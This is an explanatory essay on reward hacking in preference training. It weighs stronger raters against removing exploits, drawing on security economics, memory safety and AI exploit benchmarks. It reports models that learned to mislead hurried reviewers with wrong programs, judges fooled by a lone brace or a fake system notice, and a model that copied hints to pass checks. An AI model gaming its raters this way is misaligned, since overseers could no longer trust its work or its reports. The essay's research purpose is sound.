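# Making Raters Costlier to Exploit versus Removing the Exploit in Preference Training

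## How preference training works and what it means to exploit a rater

Preference training is a stage in building a language model. People, or automated judges standing in for them, rate the model's answers, and an optimiser then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated well. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. Developers use preference training where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can recognise one. Its weakness is that it rewards approval, and raters sometimes approve wrong answers. Developers can make such answers harder to get past the raters, or they can change the task or the rating so that a given wrong answer gets no reward. The two remedies may affect the trained model differently.

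A small programming exercise shows the problem. A cinema clerk sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people who each hold a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The clerk starts with an empty till and serves the queue in order, and the program must print whether everyone can get a ticket and the right change. A hurried reviewer might approve a program that tracks only the total amount in the till, because it correctly prints "YES" for the queue 25, 25, 50, 50 and "NO" for the queue 25, 100. But if a customer with a 100-rouble note joins the end of the first queue, the program wrongly prints "YES". When that customer arrives, the till holds 100 roubles, more than the 75 needed in change, but only as two 50-rouble notes.

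In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave this exercise to a model after preference training. The model's program was also wrong, but it passed all five tests the reviewer wrote. The training had rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs.

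### From ratings to a reward

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and it answers by sampling from that distribution. The *rater* judges those answers for training, and can be a person, a person with AI help, or an automated judge.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the standard sequence of steps widely known in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on a model called InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the policy produced several answers to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes in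 a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns to predict which of two answers to the same prompt a rater will prefer. It bases the prediction on the gap between the answers' scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and if the first answer scores one point higher, the predicted probability that the rater prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that raters actually made. This process doesn't check whether an answer is true, so a habit that reliably sways raters will affect the scores whether or not it is a good habit. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the preferred answer is often not correct,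 only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

Developers accept an imitation of human raters because people are too slow and too expensive to rate every answer that reinforcement learning uses. Even the small academic runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters, needed 76,800 verdicts each. Human judgements are worth collecting because telling a good answer from a bad one is usually much easier than writing a good one. But the cinema program is harder to check than it looks, since checking it properly takes nearly as much thought as writing it.

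Current practice is more complicated than the three steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers keep replacing both the preference data and the reward model, and that the preferences often come from a language model, which may pass on its own biases. According to Lambert, leading models go through many such rounds, mixed with training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers also prefer to collect ratings on answers from a recent version of the model they are training. A bad habit that spreads in one round therefore appears in the answers rated in the next, and the raters either catch it or approve it again.

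### Three rewards, and the gaps between them

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are often all called "reward". The *oracle reward* is true correctness. The *human reward* is what people approve under ordinary working conditions. The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, which is easy to compute automatically. In their programming task, a program earned the oracle reward only if it passed every test in a suite that people had written without a time limit, with an average of 34 tests per problem. The human reward was the verdict of a reviewer who had ten minutes. The proxy reward used only the two simplest tests, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed.

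The proxy's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. The training signal therefore reflected the judgment of hurried reviewers, including their blind spots, more than it reflected the truth.

When the proxy rewards output that people would reject, the damage tends to be visible. Wen and colleagues describe a summarisation model whose developers rewarded word overlap with reference summaries, and which produced barely readable text. A wrong answer that people also approve is harder to catch, because a developer who checks a few samples by hand is likely to approve it too.

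An *exploit* is a kind of answer that raters approve although it fails the task. Programs that handle short queues and break on longer ones are an example. Three numbers describe an exploit's prospects:

- The *acceptance rate*, *f*, is the probability that raters approve the exploit. It is their false positive rate on that kind of answer.
- The *honest reward*, *h*, is the average reward the policy earns on the same prompts by attempting the task as intended.
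- The *propensity*, *p*, is how often the policy produces the exploit when sampled.

The acceptance rate depends on the rater and the propensity on the policy, so one can be high while the other is close to zero. One automated judge that Lyu and colleagues examined accepted a single opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of maths problems. Yet before further training, their model produced that answer or anything from 13 other families of known tricks only 19 times in 174,760 samples. The honest reward depends on both how often the policy can solve the problem and how often raters recognise a correct solution.

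### How reward changes the policy

Most preference training by reinforcement learning uses some form of policy gradient. The policy samples an answer and the rater or reward model scores it. The optimiser then works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that same answer likelier, and takes a step along that direction in proportion to how much better than usual the answer scored. In symbols,

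$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the sampled answer, *θ* the model's parameters and *π* the probability the policy gives to that answer. The step size is *α* and the reward is *r*. The remaining term, *b*, is the *baseline*, typically an average of recent rewards or of the rewards for other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose raters approve one answer in five, approval is worth 1 and rejection 0, and the baseline is therefore 0.2. An approved answer gets a push of 0.8 towards higher probability, and a rejected answer gets a push of 0.2 towards lower probability. Without the baseline, a rejected answer would get no push and would lose probability only because other answers gained it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes through the proof that such a baseline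 leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so the pushes from a constant added to every reward cancel out on average. The baseline is useful because it reduces noise from one sample to the next.

The same formula shows whether an exploit will spread. The update uses only answers the policy has sampled, so an exploit that is never sampled is not reinforced, however easily it would fool the rater. A sampled exploit becomes more likely, on average, when its acceptance rate exceeds the average reward of the answers sampled with it. For example, an exploit that raters accept half the time will spread on prompts where honest attempts earn 0.2 but become less common on prompts where they earn 0.8.

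Many recent systems use a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy produces a group of answers to one prompt and each answer's reward is adjusted by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The division gives rare successes more weight. Under Lyu and colleagues' formula for groups of eight, a single approved answer gets a weight of about 2.5, while each approved answer gets about 0.5 when raters approve six.

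Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting distribution. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The larger the penalty's coefficient, beta, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely it can follow the reward. The penalty has become less common. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models omit it, and the baseline recipe in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does so even when the reward comes from a learned model of preferences.

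### Stronger raters

If exploits come from raters' mistakes, the natural remedy is better raters, and developers have three main ways of getting them.

Model-written critiques change what a rater notices. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained at OpenAI that takes a question and an answer and writes comments on possible faults, each attached to a quoted passage. A good critique of the cinema program would quote the line that adds up the till and point out that the clerk needs particular notes, which a total does not record. The critic was trained with the same pipeline described above. Contractors ranked its critiques, a reward model was trained to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on the reward model. The critic can therefore exploit its own raters by complaining convincingly about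 a bug that does not exist. Partly to guard against this, the team had contractors insert bugs into working answers before ranking the critiques, so that they knew of at least one real fault a critique should mention.

Training and selection change who the rater is and what they know to look for. For their programming study, Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, had each practise on ten programs, and kept ten of the people. They dropped those who cheated, for instance by handing in verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's, and those who carelessly failed a program because their own test was malformed. They also removed some of the people judging answers to reading questions, who agreed with whatever the model argued.

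Raters can check more when they have more time. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes per item and could run the code and look things up. With fifty minutes, a reviewer of the cinema program would probably test it with a queue of five.

All three measures work mainly by lowering *f*, the chance that an exploit gets through. They may also raise *h*, since a careful rater also recognises more correct answers. They seldom bring *f* to zero for every wrong answer a policy might produce. The reviewer who tests a queue of five catches the program that counts only the total, but may still approve one that fails on a queue of fifty. Such measures are examples of *raising cost*, which makes an exploit rarer, harder to carry out or less often accepted,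 though some version of it still earns reward. *Removal* means changing the rater or the task so that an exploit, or a whole class of exploits, earns no reward.

Making raters harder to exploit can be enough to deter a human attacker, who weighs the effort against the reward. A good lock sends many burglars elsewhere, though it would not stop a determined one. In preference training, the update makes a rejected answer slightly less likely but adds no further penalty for the thousands of samples it took to find one that raters approve. It is therefore unclear whether making raters harder to exploit would prevent training from finding exploits.

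## When attack costs protect a system and when the flaw must be removed

Computer security engineers have faced this choice for much longer than machine learning researchers have. For fifty years they have both made attacks harder and removed the flaws that make attacks possible, and their experience gives some idea of when making attacks harder is enough on its own.

### Work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing secure computers. They added two ideas from physical security but warned that these "apply only imperfectly to computer systems". One was the *work factor*, the cost of getting round a protection, which a designer should compare with the resources of a likely attacker.

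Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, taking ten seconds each time, would need about 53 days to try them all. A computer that tests a million passwords a second would need less than half a second. So a password that is adequate against a curious colleague can be nearly useless against an industrial spy.

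The calculation works because the attacker can only guess, and the designer knows how many possible guesses there are. Many protections don't depend on guessing. If a program correctly checks every user's permission before opening a file, repeated attempts won't get past it. The attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the program, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long either would take. Smith, in *Security Design Principles*, recalls that "tiger teams" of the early 1970s had systematically found such mistakes and used them to break into software systems.

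Raters present the same difficulty. A developer can measure how often reviewers approve a cinema program that counts only the total in the till, but cannot use that rate to estimate how long it would take to find another mistake that the reviewers also miss.

According to the published version of the same article (Smith, 2012), most security engineers have since come to accept the work factor because they now have experience with many more kinds of attack. But estimates of it are still hard to compare. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both rely on trial and error, but the effort differs considerably. A designer may know how much effort one attack takes and have no idea how much another would take.

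### Attackers who need a profit

Most Internet users ignore most security advice, and most of them come to no harm. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* points out that ordinary life on the Internet therefore doesn't fit the strict view of security, in which a defender has to block every attack because a determined attacker will try them all. With two billion users and even two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each attacker.

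Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains the gap by the attackers' need to make money. An attack is worth running only if

$$E\{G\} - C > 0$$

where *E{G}* is the average gain per attack and *C* is the cost. The average includes the attacks that fail. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, which is often the harder part. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. If the cost were zero, or the gain unlimited, the inequality would rule nothing out and the defender would be back to blocking everything.

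The most surprising part of the model concerns how rare good targets are. Suppose an attack takes $10 of labour per target and a success brings in $200, so that one attack in 20 has to succeed. Suppose also that one person in 100 is a *viable* target, meaning that the attack would work on them and pay. Attacking people at random then loses money: a hundred attacks cost $1,000 and bring in $200. The attacker needs some visible sign, such as an occupation or a postcode, that picks out the viable people. Herley uses Bayes' theorem to show how good the sign must be. When viable targets are rare, the requirement is approximately

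$$\frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{viable})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{not viable})} \geq \frac{T}{d}$$

where *T* is the success rate the attacker needs and *d* is the density of viable targets. In the example, the sign must be about five times as common among viable people as among the rest. If only one person in 10,000 is viable, it must be about 500 times as common.

Signs that reliably identify viable targets are rare. Herley compares them with mammograms, which flag about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy women. Even after decades of work on the test, a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women. An attacker can pursue only the most promising people, but will then miss most of the viable ones. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100,000 is viable and one attack in ten must succeed for the attacker to profit. The attacker can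 then pursue fewer than 1% of the viable targets. The rest have exactly the same weakness, but escape because finding them would cost too much.

A defender can greatly reduce harm without removing the flaw. If viable targets become ten times rarer, the attacker ends up with less than a tenth as many victims, because there are fewer targets and a smaller share of them can be found at a profit. Herley's article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* suggests creating fake bank accounts solely to waste attackers' effort.

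Herley sets out limits to the argument. It doesn't cover attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of people attacked, such as mass phishing emails, which everyone has to defend against. It also applies only to attackers who want money. Someone who wants one celebrity's password, or wants to deface one website, succeeds as soon as they get in and doesn't need to search a population for a profitable victim.

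### Removing a class of bugs

Engineers have tried both remedies on memory-safety bugs, and the results are unusually well documented. C and C++ let a program write past the end of the memory it has set aside for some data. An attacker who sends an oversized input can overwrite the data stored after it and, with enough skill, take control of the program.

For years a large part of the response was to leave such bugs in place and make them harder to exploit, using measures called *mitigations*. One puts a secret value in memory and checks whether anything has overwritten it. Another, address randomisation, loads code and data at unpredictable locations, so the attacker doesn't know where to find them. In Herley's terms, this turns an attack that would work on everyone into one that needs separate effort for each target.

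In a 2024 post on its security blog, Google says mitigations have made exploits harder to write. It credits mitigations, patching and automated bug-hunting with real improvements, but judges the three together insufficient because new memory-safety bugs keep appearing and the defences remain a burden on every product. From about 2019, the company's Android team prioritised writing new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust. Rust rejects most memory-safety errors before a program can run and halts the program at some others. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In 2025 the share was below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

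The team managed this without rewriting the old code, most of which is still in unsafe languages. Vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code, so the total falls once developers stop adding new ones. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

Google reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell along with their share, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the falling share wasn't just the result of other kinds of bug becoming more common. A more serious limitation is that these figures count bugs, not attacks. A mitigation that made every bug in Android twice as hard to exploit would not change them. The Android record is therefore good evidence that removal works, but much weaker evidence that mitigations don't.

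Vander Stoep's figures suggest that the removal is nearly complete. He counts one memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++. An estimate from a single bug is rough, but even if it were a hundred times too low, Rust's rate would still be far below that of C and C++. The bug was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers can bypass some of the language's checks. The team fixed it before release, and one of the old mitigations, which surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible zones, would have made it unexploitable anyway.

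Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a similar flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The flaw was a memory bug in a supposedly memory-safe program that cloud providers use to keep their customers apart, and it was again in an unsafe operation. The model could not turn it into a working exploit. A memory-safe language's guarantee does not apply where programmers switch it off, and it covers only memory bugs. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were of other kinds.

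### When cost amounts to removal

In encryption, making an attack require enough work has the same practical effect as removing the flaw. Anyone can try to read an encrypted message by testing every possible key. Smith notes that larger keys increase the attacker's work by increasing the number of attempts. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible keys. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a trillion of them a second would need about ten billion billion years to test them all.

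Encryption is unusual because adding a digit to the key takes the defender almost no extra computation. The defender can therefore make an attack require more computation than any attacker has, however patient they are and however badly they want the message.

But the calculation covers only guessing. A weakness in the cipher's mathematics, or a mistake in the program that implements it, may let an attacker in with much less work, and the key's length doesn't measure that risk. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, helped them find serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, including in cryptographic software. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the work factor because of indirect routes like these.

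Most mitigations for memory bugs have no equivalent of the extra digit. They raise an attacker's costs mainly by requiring skilled labour to work around them, and that labour can become cheaper.

### What AI has done to attackers' costs

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in May 2026, gives some idea of how far the cost of attacking software has fallen. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. Each task gives an AI agent a known bug, an input that triggers it, and two hours to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. With the software's standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. The companies had disabled the models' safeguards for the main tests.

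GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost about $23 each, but Herley's inequality averages over failed attempts too. Across all the tasks, the model's attempts cost about $35 each, or roughly $260 per working exploit. The same calculation gives about $420 for the earlier GPT-5.4, which succeeded on 54 tasks.

Switching on the standard defences cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models with every deployed defence on, using 41 known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a bug, so skilled people evidently found the work hard. Mythos Preview achieved full control of the engine on 18 of the 41 bugs. Of the eight publicly available models in the study, only GPT-5.5 achieved full control, on one bug and with its vendor's own software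 tool.

These results are more informative about mitigations than the Android figures are. The defences around V8 stopped nearly every attempt by the public models of the time, but the same defences failed on almost half the bugs against a more capable model. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) put Mythos Preview's total at 21, counting runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to finish up. They work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude trials for ExploitBench itself, although Lee and Brumley's team verified the results. Epoch AI's outside review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, also called the model a major advance in exploit development.

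In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview reached the protected data on 226 tasks, but on 69 of those it did not use the bug that the task was about. Anyone who had estimated the system's work factor from the difficulty of that one bug would have overestimated it.

Carlini and colleagues give the costs of two complete attacks on the Linux kernel, each starting from known bugs. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per bug. In the same post, they report that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50. But it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

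Cheaper attacks also change who is worth attacking. In the earlier example, the attacker paid $10 per target and needed one success in 20. If AI did the same labour for ten cents, one success in 2,000 would be enough. With one viable person in 10,000, the attacker would then need a sign five times as common among viable people as among others, instead of 500 times. Herley writes that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted". This kind of protection shrinks as the attacker's costs fall, even if nothing about people's computers changes.

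Other protections lose less when attacks become cheaper. If guessing keys became a hundred times cheaper, adding seven bits to each key would more than make up for it. If a safe programming language really has ruled out a bug, cheap labour doesn't make it easier to exploit.

### When cost deters

Whether a policy in training can be deterred at all depends on which costs affect it, but the four conditions for deterring human attackers are fairly clear.

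- The attacker has to bear the cost. Someone who guesses passwords on hijacked computers uses a great deal of electricity and pays for none of it, so making each guess slower may not put them off until it also costs them time.
- The attacker has to be able to stop. A criminal can look at a poor return and give up. A computer worm, once released, spreads to whatever machine it can reach, and it does not turn back because the next one is hardly worth infecting.
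- There has to be something better to do with the effort. Herley remarks that anyone who could pick out extremely rare victims accurately enough might do better to leave crime for a career in machine learning. An attacker with no alternative will accept a much lower return.
- The budget has to be limited. The four-letter password holds against someone at a terminal and fails against an organisation with a large computer. A rich attacker can also pay for a long run of failures to get one success, as the thousand runs on OpenBSD did.

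Not every protection needs all four. A long enough encryption key will stop even an attacker who has no better option and would never give up, because the attacker's budget runs out first. Most people in Herley's model are safe because attacking them would be unprofitable, even though many criminals could afford to attack any one of them. That safety depends on the attacker's choice, so it can disappear when the attacker's costs or alternatives change. Removing the flaw works whatever the attacker's budget or motives, as long as the flaw is gone and no other flaw can serve instead.

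## Which costs reach a policy trained by gradient

One argument against relying on better raters is that training will eventually find whatever gets past them, because a policy loses nothing by searching. A burglar loses a night by trying a hundred doors, but on this view a policy can produce a hundred thousand answers without any loss.

The argument conflates three costs that a human attacker faces. *Search* is the sampling and computation needed to find an exploit. *Execution* is the difficulty of producing a convincing wrong answer. *Failure* is the loss of reward when raters reject an attempt. Only a cost that changes the update can change what the policy learns, so the formula for the update shows which of the three matter.

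### Looking for each cost in the update

For a given policy and baseline, an approved exploit produces the same update whether it is the first sample or the fifty-thousandth, because the update for a sampled answer contains no term that counts earlier samples.

The developer pays for all those samples, and exploitation can lower the bill. The main training runs by Lyu and colleagues took an average of 4.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Runs in which a trick came to dominate took only 2.7 hours because the answers became short, while the others took 5.5 to 7. A developer could subtract some reward for every word in an answer, but that would penalize long answers rather than long searches.

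The difficulty of executing an exploit matters only through what the policy can produce. A policy that writes a convincing wrong program once in ten thousand attempts will rarely sample one, but when it does and raters approve, the update makes that program more likely. The difficulty therefore shrinks with each success, whereas a forger who needs a week to make a convincing banknote needs another week for the next one. When the difficulty makes an attempt clumsy, raters reject it and the attempt fails.

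Training could not reinforce an exploit that the policy could never produce. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But language models turn scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that never gives exactly zero. In practice, protection against reinforcing the exploit depends on how many samples the developer can afford.

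Failed exploits do affect the update. While an exploit is still rare, the baseline is about equal to the average reward for honest attempts. If that average is 0.2, an approved exploit has an advantage of 0.8 and a rejected one has an advantage of −0.2, so the exploit breaks even if raters approve one attempt in five. If the average is 0.75, the advantages are 0.25 and −0.75, so the exploit needs three approvals to offset each rejection.

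It is therefore true that the policy pays nothing for search, but false that it pays nothing for failed attempts.

GRPO, which compares each answer with others in its group, is an exception on very hard prompts. If raters reject every answer in a group, all the rewards equal the group's mean, so the update neither reinforces nor discourages any answer. With groups of eight and honest attempts that succeed one time in five, about 17% of groups would fail completely. If honest attempts succeed one time in fifty, about 85% would, so most rejected exploits on such prompts go unpenalized.

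### The threshold

The break-even point can be worked out for any mixture of exploits and honest attempts. Suppose the policy produces the exploit with probability *p* and otherwise makes an honest attempt. Its average reward is *pf* + (1 − *p*)*h*. A lemma in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives the rule for a softmax policy: each option's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the gap between its own reward and the average. For the exploit, that rate is

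$$p\,\big[f - pf - (1-p)h\big] = p(1-p)(f-h)$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is positive as long as the policy produces both kinds of answer, so without a KL penalty, the exploit becomes more common when *f* exceeds *h* and less common when *f* is below *h*. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of this shift but not its direction. If there are several exploits, each one becomes more common only if its reward exceeds the average reward of all the answers, including the other exploits.

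Suppose that critiques and extra time halve an exploit's acceptance rate *f*, from 0.6 to 0.3, without changing the honest reward *h*. The exploit still becomes rarer on easy prompts, where *h* is 0.75, and still spreads on hard prompts, where *h* is only 0.2. To make it rarer on the hard prompts, raters would have to bring *f* below 0.2.

They have, however, slowed the exploit's spread. On hard prompts the gap between *f* and *h* has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, so the exploit at first spreads about a quarter as fast. In a short run, that can be enough to keep it from taking hold. In one experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the judge accepted a fake system notice on 30% of problems and the starting policy's ordinary output on 26%. The notice was only just above the threshold, and it did not spread in 300 steps.

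Rad and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about imperfect raters. In their model, errors slow learning but do not change its final result, provided raters accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. They tested this by adding random errors to the verdicts on Python exercises while training a three-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose when the verdicts were better than chance and fell when they were worse.

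The two results differ because the exploit competes with different alternatives. Rad and colleagues treat correct answers as options that training can reinforce directly, so a wrong answer competes with the acceptance rate of correct ones. That is reasonable for a single problem that the policy sees many times. Across thousands of different problems, though, the policy has to learn how to be correct, while a trick such as answering with a single brace works the same way on all of them. Until the policy learns to solve the problems, the exploit competes with honest attempts, most of which may fail. The Python experiment also contained no exploit to learn, because its random errors favored no particular kind of wrong answer.

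Their model is still a reminder that *h*, the policy's honest reward, can rise. An exploit with an acceptance rate of 0.3 stops spreading if *h* climbs from 0.2 to above 0.3. This has to happen early, because once the exploit accounts for most of the samples, few honest attempts remain for the policy to improve on.

The threshold also leaves out how a neural network shares parameters between answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which an automatic check gives the reward and sometimes accepts wrong answers. They find two pressures on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. One comes from rewarding wrong answers, and it strengthens as their share grows. The other comes from rewarding correct answers, because an update that favours them may also favour wrong answers that resemble them. This second pressure can speed up an exploit or slow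 it down.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The reward depended only on the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. Copying the hint therefore always earned the reward, while trying to apply the rules sometimes failed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

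### Charging for rejected exploits

Ordinary training treats a rejected exploit just like an honest mistake. Suppose instead that a rejected exploit loses *c* points and an honest failure still scores zero. The exploit's average reward becomes *f* − (1 − *f*)*c*, and it spreads only if

$$f > \frac{h+c}{1+c}$$

With an honest reward of 0.2, a penalty of 1 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, so the better raters now make a difference. At an acceptance rate of 0.6 the exploit only matches the honest reward, and at 0.3 it averages −0.4 and becomes rarer.

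| Penalty for a rejected exploit | Threshold when *h* = 0.2 | Threshold when *h* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.975 |

The threshold gets closer to 1 as the penalty grows but never reaches it. An exploit that raters always approve never incurs the penalty, so no value of *c* discourages its use.

The penalty works only if raters can tell an exploit from an honest mistake. Applying the penalty *c* to every rejected answer doesn't change the threshold, because it lowers average reward most for whichever kind of answer is rejected more often, and the comparison is again between *f* and *h*. If raters confuse the two only some of the time, the penalty still raises the threshold, but by less. Suppose raters recognise every exploit they reject but also mistake a quarter of honest failures for exploits. With *h* at 0.2 and a penalty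 of 1, the average reward for honest attempts falls from 0.2 to zero, and the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

This distinction may be hard to draw in practice. The cinema program that counts only the total in the till could be a trick that training has reinforced or a mistake that any beginner might make. The code can be identical in both cases, so a rater would need other evidence, such as how often the policy makes the same mistake on problems it can otherwise solve.

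Exploits that raters approve are an even harder problem. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect them from the training record, even if it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. They compare a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The check gives the same verdicts in both, so training goes the same way and leaves the same record. An alarm based on that record would go off equally often whether or not any accepted answers were wrong.

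Moya and colleagues therefore add audits that check whether an accepted answer is correct. They use the results to push the policy away from accepted errors without slowing the rise in acceptance. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits were always right, which is much easier to achieve for digits than for essays.

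Audits can also deter an exploit that ordinary raters always approve. Suppose auditors recheck a quarter of approved answers and give each exploit they find a score of −3 instead of 1. The exploit's average reward is then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, which is less than an honest answer's reward of 0.2. This works only if the auditors can recognise the exploit.

### False alarms

A stronger rater may also reject more correct answers, for instance by believing a critic's false report of a bug. This lowers *h*, which in turn lowers the acceptance rate an exploit needs.

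Suppose honest attempts on hard prompts are correct a quarter of the time, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and none of the others. The average reward for honest attempts is 0.2, so an exploit with an acceptance rate of 0.18 gradually disappears. Suppose the raters then get a critic that cuts the exploit's acceptance rate to 0.12 but raises so many false alarms that they accept only 40% of correct answers. The exploit's reward has fallen by a third, but the honest reward has fallen by half, to 0.1, so the exploit begins to spread.

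In the model of Rad and colleagues, learning depends on how often raters accept correct answers minus how often they accept wrong ones, so the two kinds of error count equally. A developer who measures how many more bugs a critic catches also needs to measure how the critic changes the acceptance of correct answers, especially on hard prompts, where *h* is already low.

### What a policy has in common with a deterrable attacker

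Human attackers are easiest to deter when they bear the cost of an attack, can stop, have something better to do and have a limited budget. A policy only partly meets these conditions.

A policy trained by gradient loses reward when an exploit fails, but the time and compute spent finding the exploit don't affect its reward. Measures that make raters reject an exploit more often can therefore deter the policy from using it, while measures that only make training slower or more expensive put pressure on the developer.

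Training can reduce a policy's use of an exploit without the policy deciding to stop. When *f* is below *h*, each round makes the exploit rarer, but this is reversible. An exploit with an acceptance rate of 0.3 would decline on prompts where honest attempts are accepted at a rate of 0.75. If the developer then moved to harder prompts, where the honest rate is 0.2, any remaining use of the exploit would start to spread.

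A policy that exploits the rater gives up the honest reward, *h*. On problems it can usually solve, *h* is high, and even a fairly successful exploit gets less reward than honest work. On problems it cannot solve at all, *h* is close to zero, and almost any acceptance rate makes the exploit more rewarding. Developers may therefore be least able to rely on deterrence for the tasks on which they most want the policy to improve.

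Only the developer's budget limits search. It can prevent exploitation by running out before the policy has sampled an exploit often enough to learn it, but a larger run removes that protection. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model the policy as an agent that divides its own limited effort among many aspects of quality, and prove that it neglects those the evaluation does not measure. They assume only that the policy behaves as if it were making this choice, and suggest checking that with a test economists use on consumers. The assumption is plausible within a single answer, which has a maximum length. It does not extend to search across answers, because a wasted sample does not reduce the length available to the next one.

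### Does training search for flaws?

Training can miss an exploit that meets the threshold, even though the exploit would be better rewarded than honest work. Gradient descent reinforces what the policy has already done, without planning how to get around the raters.

Alignment researcher Alex Turner makes this argument at length in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which describes reward as a chisel that shapes a network, not necessarily a goal that the network pursues. Rewarding an agent for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Such an agent has no reason to look for ways to fool the judge, unlike an agent that cares about the judge's score, which Turner thinks developers should avoid building. The essay also quotes Richard Ngo's point that training samples shape an agent, so the extreme cases that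 would score highest matter less.

On this view, a rater only has to be right about the answers the policy actually gives. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues offer some support for this. They trained one policy against a vulnerable judge without first teaching the policy any of the known tricks. It used the tricks in only five of 76,800 samples, and none of them took hold.

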